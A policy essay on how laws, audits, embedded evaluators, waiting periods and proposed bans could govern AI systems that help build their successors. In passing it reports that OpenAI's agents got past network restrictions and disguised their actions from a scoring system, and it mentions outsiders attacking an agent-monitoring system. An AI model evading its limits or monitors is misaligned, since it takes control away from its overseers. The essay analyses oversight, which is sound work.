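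Trading regulators also have a convenient place for controls, because every order has to pass from the firm to the exchange. The nearest equivalents in an AI laboratory are the computers used to train a successor model and the network connections agents use to reach the outside world. A company could limit both without listing everything its model might do. It would have to keep testing those limits, since OpenAI's agents got past their network restrictions in July. Even if the limits held, they would not show whether the successor was safe, because a training run can stay within its computing limit and still produce a model with abilities nobody expected.

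## Duties to assess, disclose and admit auditors

Suppose a laboratory finishes training model A in February and uses it for the code and experiments for model B. B is ready in May and does the same for model C, which goes on sale in August. If a rule applies only at release, a regulator can't examine anything until August, and can then examine only C. If A introduced a flaw, B and C may both have it by then.

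Anthropic's work in 2026 was close to this. The models behind the acceleration that METR measured were unreleased, according to The Indian Express. A company may also run a model internally with fewer safeguards than customers get, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. METR argued in January 2025 that testing a model before release does not adequately manage its risks.

A few recent laws require companies to look for dangers in how they use their own models and to report what they find to a government.

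### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) came into force in January 2026. It covers developers of models whose training takes more than 10^26 operations. That much training would take about three months on 30,000 chips, if each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

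A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company reviews those risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the risk that a model used internally evades the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public doesn't see them.

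The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The act therefore covers loss of control but not self-improvement itself. A model that doubles the speed of research matters under the act only if someone can foresee that it will lead to one of these three. If self-improvement makes a system harder to predict, the company will also have fewer foreseeable risks to report.

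The threshold of 10^26 operations has a similar weakness. The count includes later retraining, so a developer cannot avoid the law by splitting a long training run into shorter ones. But it does not explicitly include the computing power that agents use to design a successor. An agent that rewrites its own harness uses very little computing power and does not change the model's weights, so the duty to publish a new report on a "substantially modified" model may not apply.

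SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. That rule might not have required OpenAI to report the July attack. Two of the four kinds of incident involve death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A third involves harm from a catastrophic risk, and the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did try to disguise their actions from the scoring system, but lawyers could argue about whether that met this definition.

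California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is about what a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in every ten minutes.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires a similar framework. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* that under both the New York and California laws, a company only has to describe how it uses outside assessors. The RAISE Act also has no protection for whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

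Illinois went further in SB 315, which passed the state's House of Representatives 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Most of it takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that large developers must send the state summaries on internal use every three months, as in California, and report incidents within 72 hours. From 1 January 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

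The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework and whether its internal controls work. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the report must recommend improvements to the way the company ensures compliance. What the auditor can check depends on what the company promised. For example, if the framework says that staff will test each new model for hacking skills before using it internally, the auditor can find out whether they did. But the auditor can't check compliance with a limit on how much of the next model's design an AI may do unless the framework sets one.

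Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, as Wilson Sonsini explains, so anyone harmed by a violation could not sue under it. A fact sheet by Carahsoft, which sells technology to public agencies, lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement that identifies the company and its owners.

In their first drafts from 2025, two other California bills covered the auditors themselves. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify developers, giving those developers a defence against some lawsuits. SB 813's scheme resembles Scherer's certificates and has the same difficulty with a product that changes after certification.

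All the state laws could be short-lived, because the White House has proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws. The framework had not been enacted when AGORA collected its copy in July (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems barely apply to AI laboratories, but its separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then protect the model against theft, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, including those from its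 development.

Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must examine. It also lists capabilities that may be sources of risk, including a model's ability to improve itself and to automate AI research, so it addresses self-improvement more directly than SB 53 does. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators, except for models about as safe as one already assessed. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused and can show compliance in some other way.

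These duties fall on companies that place a model on the European market. A recital to the Act says that a company's own model generally does not count as placed on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others. The laboratory in the example could argue that A and B were internal tools, and that it had no duties under the Act until it was preparing to sell C. The Commission could reply that a model that designs the company's main product is essential to providing that product. Courts have not settled the point.

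| Law | Whom it covers | Internal use | Outside check | Applies from | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework, and summaries to the state every three months | The company describes its own practice | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Framework similar to California's | The company describes its own practice | January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million if repeated |
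| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Framework, and summaries to the state every three months | Annual independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 | Civil penalties that only the attorney general can seek |
| EU AI Act | Models on the EU market, presumed risky above 10^25 operations | Risks from developing a model that reaches the market | Independent evaluators, under the code | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

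For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, as much as 1,500 separate violations in California.

### Evaluators inside the company

Quarterly summaries and yearly audits are slow compared with the work they cover, since Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Someone working inside the company could notice a problem within days.

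In September, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and study the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* said this work had begun and included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

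Such access is new. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its tests for AI companies as informal pilots and said that no formal arrangements guaranteed it access. By early 2026 it was assessing the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Outsiders have already found problems the companies missed. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and in March METR reported several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and found more. Evaluators are also willing to criticise their hosts in public. In May METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research.

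METR's study of the pace of Anthropic's research is the best evidence on how deep access works, although Anthropic regards it as separate from the embedded evaluators' work. Anthropic supplied most of what METR asked for. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, it withheld information in a few cases because it considered it too sensitive, and the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers who knew the subject especially well spent a lot of time collecting data, running analyses and giving feedback. METR could hardly have understood the data so quickly without them, but relying on them meant it learned about the company partly from people the company had chosen.

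The arrangement was much weaker on publication because Anthropic removed most of the important evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. The earlier report on four companies had few redactions that mattered to its conclusions. Companies may be more willing to let outsiders describe their safety problems than how they got faster, which is what a regulator of self-improvement most needs to know.

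Mowshowitz thinks Congress should read the whole report, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. The arrangement depends little on the law. Anthropic invited METR, decided what METR could see and could end its access, and Congress might need a subpoena to see the full report.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison is useful, but those supervisors are public officials who can enter a bank without its consent, read its confidential records unredacted, and order it to stop an unsafe practice. An evaluator at an AI company has none of these powers unless a legislature grants them.

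### A voluntary accord and a proposed compact

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for outside evaluation but does not legally require companies to allow it. Each company promises controls during training and use, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method.

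The accord's promised controls cover training, so they apply to work inside the company. It also includes Meta, which had refused to sign the European code. But nobody has to publish an auditor's report or show it to the government, and a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring contrasts the accord with Trump's June order, which set up voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release.

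The signatories themselves allow that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

The UK has proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers tell governments and the public about risks and incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI is a force for good. The state laws and embedded evaluators already pursue the first three, and an international agreement could extend them to laboratories outside the United States and Europe.

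The compact is only a proposal so far. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the AI Security Institute is to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Andy Burnham hopes leaders will agree on the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. If Anthropic kept finishing models at last summer's rate, it would train about nine more before the Manchester meeting.

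### Secrets, independence and cost

Companies object that outsiders could leak their secrets. The fear is reasonable, because a leak could give rivals the details that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Hackers also target evaluators. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

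The risk of leaking a company's methods is a good reason to limit what evaluators publish, but not to keep information from a regulator. Evaluators can work on the company's own computers without taking files away. SB 53 lets a company remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes, but the company must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. A legislature could also give cleared officials the right to read that text. They would have to protect it well, since an office that holds every laboratory's methods would be an attractive target.

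Critics of the evaluators have the opposite worry, that evaluators are too close to the companies. Donors fund METR, and committed around $71 million to it in six months of 2026. But METR needs companies to give it access, and it says in *Featured Research* that it has advised developers on the kind of safety policies it now reviews. An evaluator that depends on a company for future access has a reason to soften its criticism, even if the company pays it no fee.

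The Illinois rule on financial interests deals with part of this problem, but the developer still chooses its auditor and pays it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggests that this matters. It reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated by other people. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories began to pollute less. Illinois could easily copy the random assignment and central fund. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because far fewer people know how to audit a frontier laboratory than how to measure smoke.

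Cost is the weakest objection for companies this large. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about half a year of one person's work. Even if a full audit cost $5 million, including the time of the company's own employees, that would be 1% of revenue for the smallest company that California counts as large. Several laws with different deadlines add paperwork, which Illinois has tried to reduce by recognising compliance with certain other regimes. The burden would be much heavier for a small laboratory. The revenue threshold protects small laboratories, but it also exempts any with a dangerous method from most of the rules.

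### Knowing without being able to stop

The laws make it harder for a company to mislead people about its own progress. METR was able to find that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration because it could compare the public version with the private one. An auditor with access to both versions could make the same comparison, but an official who received only a summary could not. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith, and protects covered employees who report serious dangers. Illinois requires companies to give monthly updates to employees who report a problem through the internal process, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. This makes a warning harder to ignore.

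Such a warning could have helped at OpenAI before the July attack. An outside evaluator with no deadline to meet might have pressed the company to stop the test.

Under SB 53, the state would still have to persuade the company to halt a risky training run. Suppose that California's Office of Emergency Services learns from a summary that a model has begun to choose the experiments for its own successor, and that the company considers the risk acceptable. The office can ask questions or alert the governor, and the attorney general can act if the company has broken its framework or lied about it. Otherwise, SB 53 gives them no power to halt the run. If the framework would prevent the run, the company can relax it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

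The Commission has more power, since it can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious systemic risk. But those orders apply to models on the European market, and model A never reached it.

Even a regulator with the power to intervene may do so too late. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 although its supervisors had found serious weaknesses in how it managed risk. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. The supervisors had the legal authority to demand changes, and a bank's balance sheet is much easier to understand than an AI model's weights.

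## Waiting periods, licences and bans on AI that builds AI

A regulator can learn through reporting laws that a model has begun to help design its successor, but most of these laws give the regulator no way to stop the work. In the second half of 2026, politicians, campaigners and the head of Anthropic proposed limits on AI development. The mildest would make each new model wait before it helps with research, while the strictest would halt the training of all advanced models and permanently ban some of them.

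### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end, companies use models for routine work, such as writing code that filters data, as they have for years. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without people intervening or understanding the process. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

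In November Amodei suggested a legal waiting period that would fall between these extremes. Under the proposal, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), a company that trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The Turkish broadcaster NTV reports in *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) that Amodei would allow narrow exceptions for work on safety and on alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match what people intend.

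The waiting period is one of five principles Amodei wants Congress to adopt. Companies would also have to assess the risks of training and internal use, and disclose serious incidents. Government bodies or licensed testers would check models for dangers such as hacking ability and loss of control, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Finally, an agency could halt the training or use of an extremely capable model that did not meet safety standards.

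This last power goes further than Anthropic had asked for in June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said the government should be able to "block or deter the deployment" of very dangerous models, and warned against heavy-handed regulation. A power over deployment might come too late if a company had already used a dangerous model to build two more, while a power over training could have stopped the second of those from being built.

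Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to his plan. But a control rod absorbs neutrons, so each fission causes fewer further fissions, whereas a waiting period delays the next model without reducing the improvement that each model brings. Reactors have a similar delay, because a small share of their neutrons appear seconds after the fission that produced them. This slows the reaction enough for operators to move the rods. Similarly, a waiting period is useful mainly if someone has the power to act on what they learn during it.

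### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait for itself, as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. The company may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

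The company also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will postpone it further if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He said it let staff move to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in the company's internal systems. Anthropic has also held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

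Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this is restraint. Freedom Bunker points out that Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, and described it as a way to protect the model's weights from theft. One critic it quotes thinks the company missed its schedule and presented the delay as a moral choice. Both explanations could be true, since a company may postpone a training run for several reasons and mention the most flattering one. Anthropic did take a commercial risk if its rivals kept working, since the leading American companies are, according to Amodei, rarely more than a few months apart.

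Anthropic released two new frontier models in November, before it paused. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that OpenAI also took steps to slow development, and that both companies kept releasing frontier models while saying they meant to moderate the pace rather than stop. A company can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses.

### How a wait changes the pace of improvement

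An example shows what a waiting period would do if AI did speed up its own development. Suppose people working without AI need 180 days to produce a model, every successor requires the same amount of research, and each model doubles the speed of the work. The first four cycles then take 180, 90, 45 and 22.5 days.

The rule restricts only the new model, so people can continue their research during the 60-day wait. The wait would set a minimum cycle length of 60 days only if all research stopped until it ended. In the second cycle, people work at the original speed for 60 days, which leaves research that would take another 120 days at that speed. The new model works twice as fast and finishes it in 60 days, so the whole cycle takes 120 days.

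In the third cycle, the first model does 120 days' worth of research during the wait. The second model then does the remaining 60 days' worth in 15 days, so the cycle takes 75 days. In the fourth cycle, the second model needs only 45 days to do all the research, so the next model is ready while the third is still in its waiting period.

The table extends the calculation to other rules. All figures are in days, rounded to one decimal place for single cycles and to whole days for the total.

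| Rule | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 | Cycle 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 180 | 90 | 45 | 22.5 | 11.3 | 349 |
| 14-day wait | 180 | 97 | 52 | 29.5 | 18.3 | 377 |
| 60-day wait | 180 | 120 | 75 | 45 | 30 | 450 |
| 90-day wait | 180 | 135 | 90 | 45 | 45 | 495 |
| 60-day wait, all research stops | 180 | 150 | 105 | 82.5 | 71.3 | 589 |

The 60-day wait delays the fifth model by about 100 days, but the cycles keep getting shorter. The wait also gives people at least 60 days to study each model before it helps build a more capable one. However, they would have more and more to study, with three models waiting at once by the end of the sixth cycle.

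A law could set a true minimum wait by requiring a gap between one frontier training run and the next, regardless of which model did the research. Alternatively, the agency in Amodei's proposal could lengthen the wait as the cycles got shorter, though it would have to notice the change quickly.

The example probably exaggerates the speed. METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled over about a year, during which the company produced several models. Pre-training also takes weeks or months, however fast the research goes. If every training run took 60 days, every cycle in the table would last at least that long, even without a law. A 60-day wait would then be over before the successor was ready, and would work much more as Amodei intends.

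### When the wait begins, and for which model

The effect of a waiting period depends heavily on what counts as "significantly greater capabilities". Suppose the wait applies only to a model that is at least 10% better than the one before, by some agreed measure. A company could then train eight models, each 9% better than the last, and almost double its capabilities without ever having to wait. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period.

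They would also have to decide when the wait begins. Amodei counts from the end of training, but developers save working copies of a model during training, and a half-finished frontier model may already be a better researcher than the last finished one. Unless the law also covered these copies, a company could use one for weeks before the wait started.

The exemption for safety work is sensible, because a wait that stopped people from using a new model to look for its own faults would defeat the purpose. But much research is useful both for safety and for building the next model. If a model writes a program that makes safety experiments run twice as fast, it may also speed up the training of the model's successor. The law could require companies to keep the results of exempt work separate from other research until the wait ended, but researchers could still use what they had learned from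 it.

A waiting period might also narrow the leading company's advantage. If only models that advance the frontier have to wait, a company that merely catches up with the leader can use its new model at once. This weakens the suspicion that Anthropic wants the rule to protect its lead, but Anthropic would have a commercial reason to support it if it expected to fall behind.

A laboratory where AI writes most of the code and people approve each training run could keep working under this rule, but it would have to use its previous model for capability research until the new model's waiting period ended. The rule would apply in the same way whether the research director had read everything before approving the run or only a three-page summary. This is an advantage, because a regulator can check a date more easily than whether a person understood what she signed. The wait would also give the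 director two or three months to examine what she had approved.

### Khanna's ban on self-improving models

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, is planning a Human Control Over AI Act that would outlaw models that recursively self-improve, according to a summary described in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also outlaw any model that alters its core objectives, or the controls that contain it or shut it down, without human involvement. Both bans would stay in force until the government had safeguards in place and a new agency had approved the activity.

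The agency would also license the training and deployment of frontier models and place independent auditors in every frontier laboratory. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Khanna announced the plan in late September but does not appear to have introduced the bill by early December, so its exact wording is unknown.

That wording would decide whether the laboratory with approved training runs could stay open. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports that Khanna told NBC he meant "AI that can train itself", without people training it any more, and that nobody can make it yet. On this reading the laboratory would be legal, because people still start each run. A company could keep it legal by having someone sign the approvals, even if AI made every other decision.

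But a prosecutor could read "recursively self-improve" to include any process in which each model is better at producing the next. A laboratory's staff and AI would together meet that description once improved models measurably sped up the research. This reading could ban most of what Anthropic and OpenAI do, while the narrower one might ban nothing that exists today. Because the bill includes criminal penalties, a court would probably prefer the narrower reading if the text left any doubt.

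The part about containment and shutdown controls is easier to apply because these controls are mostly ordinary software, and a company can record who or what edited them. A model's "core objectives" are much harder to check because nobody can read them in the weights, and any retraining might alter them slightly.

Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches or logging would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Without an exception for approved tests, these penalties could make some safety research a crime. For example, OpenAI's hacking test in July would have measured less of its models' ability if every safeguard had been on. A better rule would require testers to get permission and add other protections.

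### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have introduced a stricter measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* says the House version defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, which is also the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the bill's threshold every year.

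Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a system above the threshold, or deploying an unreleased one, until the department is fully staffed and has made its safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

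The pause would close the laboratory where people approve each run, as well as one where people wrote every line of code. The bill therefore does not need to define self-improvement, because a regulator can count operations without asking who designed the experiment. However, an agent built on a model below the threshold could rewrite its own tools every night without breaking the rule. Unless the bill makes an exception, the pause would also prevent a company from retraining an advanced model to repair a safety fault.

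The length of the pause would be unpredictable, because a President who opposed it could shorten it by staffing the new department quickly, and the Senate could prolong it, if it wished, by refusing to confirm the department's leaders.

The bill would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that anyone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Standard instead describes a system that surpasses human abilities across most fields, which would be harder to meet. Models already match people at many kinds of writing, programming and mathematics, so the sponsors' definition might cover products on sale today.

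According to The Standard, the bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. This provision comes closest to a rule about self-improvement. A laboratory's programming model would be an obvious target if it wrote most of the code for ever more capable successors, but the provision might also cover a general tool for designing chips. The department would have to decide how direct the help must be for the restriction to apply.

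Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means being dissolved. Prison could deter people whom damages do not, because an executive, unlike the owners in the trillion-dollar example, could lose more than the company.

The sponsors introduced the bill weeks before an election in which AI was a leading issue, but some of its supporters worked in the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because he thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the present course would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

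### An international call, and a reply

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Kenya and the President of the European Commission. They want companies to test models before deployment and allow independent evaluation, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring countries together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

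The call does not mention self-improvement. It says that AI must stay under human "direction, oversight and control", which the laboratory with approved training runs could already claim to satisfy. Testing before deployment would not affect the laboratory's internal work unless "deployment" included a company's own use. The call is also not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that it sets no thresholds and that the United States, China, Britain and France are not among the signatories. Its value is mostly diplomatic, because governments that could not agree on a slowdown have agreed that outsiders should check the companies' work.

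The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, welcomed the call but wanted much more. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026), the institute's policy director, repeats UN human rights chief Volker Türk's demand that countries press companies to limit RSI immediately, until researchers find a way to make it safe. Brakel also opposes any law that would shield the companies from liability. He wants governments to invest in hardware that could help verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

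His statement does not explain what limiting RSI would involve. Anthropic could call its 14-day wait a limit, and a government could use the same word for a ban. It is also unclear when the limit would be lifted, because developers, regulators and campaigners would probably disagree about when the research was finished. People at the laboratory with approved runs would not know whether they had to change anything.

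### Is 14 days enough?

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds Anthropic's offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop AI from taking control. If each generation waits 14 days and no progress happens during the waits, people gain 84 days.

As he says, this is generous. In the worked example, the previous model keeps working at half the new model's speed, so a 14-day wait delays the next model by only seven days in the early cycles. Six such waits would gain about 38 days, less than half his figure.

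Anthropic could reply that 14 days is a first experiment, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. Two weeks is enough to run automated tests and find obvious faults, but much too short for an investigation like METR's, which took eleven weeks. The experiment may be more useful for learning whether a company can keep a new model away from its own researchers at all.

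In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says that even the longer wait of 60 to 90 days would let the industry get dangerously close to full RSI. He also says nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. The worked example supports him if each model doubles the speed of research. If gains shrink from one cycle to the next, the same wait might slow a loop that was going to level off anyway.

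Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy plans, argue instead that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose later, so a company could pass each official check and continue just as dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This criticism applies especially to waiting periods, which can end without anyone having learned more about the model's dangers. The law could instead require the company to show specific results before using the new model, though Westover and Sheffield would still doubt the tests.

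Häggström believes Anthropic should stop now, whatever its competitors do, because a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. Whether Anthropic should stop alone depends partly on whether each company's work adds its own risk, as in Conitzer's game. If it does, Anthropic would make everyone safer by stopping. Otherwise, stopping alone would achieve little, though it might influence other companies, as Anthropic says it wants its safety practices to do.

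Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had backed was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden certain state laws and prevented the government from blocking dangerous models except when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has since promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities as chief executive. Anthropic's response to the first bill that contains them will be better evidence of its commitment than further written statements.

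### Checking that a company has complied

An inspector could miss a violation of the waiting period. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but a researcher who asks a new model for advice on its successor may need only a paragraph of its output, which no one outside the building would notice.

The check therefore has to happen inside the company. Anthropic could program its servers to refuse requests from capability researchers until the wait had ended, and embedded evaluators could try to get around the block. The evaluators could also examine records of which model each research agent had used. If 1% of research sessions broke the rule, a random sample of 300 sessions would have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. Sampling works only if the records are complete, which is a good argument for Khanna's penalty on people who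 disable logging.

The Sanders–Casar pause would be easier to verify from outside than a waiting period. The 30,000 chips assumed earlier would reach 10^25 operations in about ten days. A company that tried to hide the training run by using only 1,000 chips would need more than nine months. Inspectors who could count chips and measure electricity use would have a fair chance of finding the large run, and hardware that recorded its own use could help them find smaller ones. These methods would not reveal which model had written the training code, which is what a waiting period restricts.

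An agreement between countries would need such checks even more, because its members could not send police into each other's laboratories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. In a letter that Fortune (2026) reported in July, employees of AI companies wrote that the world lacks "the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

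AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic measures, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. A government can demand records from companies on its territory without waiting for a treaty. The project defines pacing as controlling when AI above a certain capability level is developed in a given place. A waiting period controls this only indirectly, since a company could still reach that level just as soon by buying more chips or hiring more people.

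In December, US lawmaker Ro Khanna called for a global pause on recursive self-improvement with "robust verification", but conceded that a comprehensive treaty would not happen soon with President Trump in office, according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*.

### Prospects after the November elections

The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the new members take office in January 2027. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona who helped introduce it, wants her party to put a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda from the first day.

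A pause would be hard to get through Congress. Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If everyone voted, that would require up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even with every Democrat in favour. Trump's administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, according to The Standard, and many Democrats may not support a pause either.

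Milder bills have a better chance of passing. In August, Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would monitor how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office. An agency would need such measurements to decide how long a waiting period should be, though taking them would not slow anyone down.

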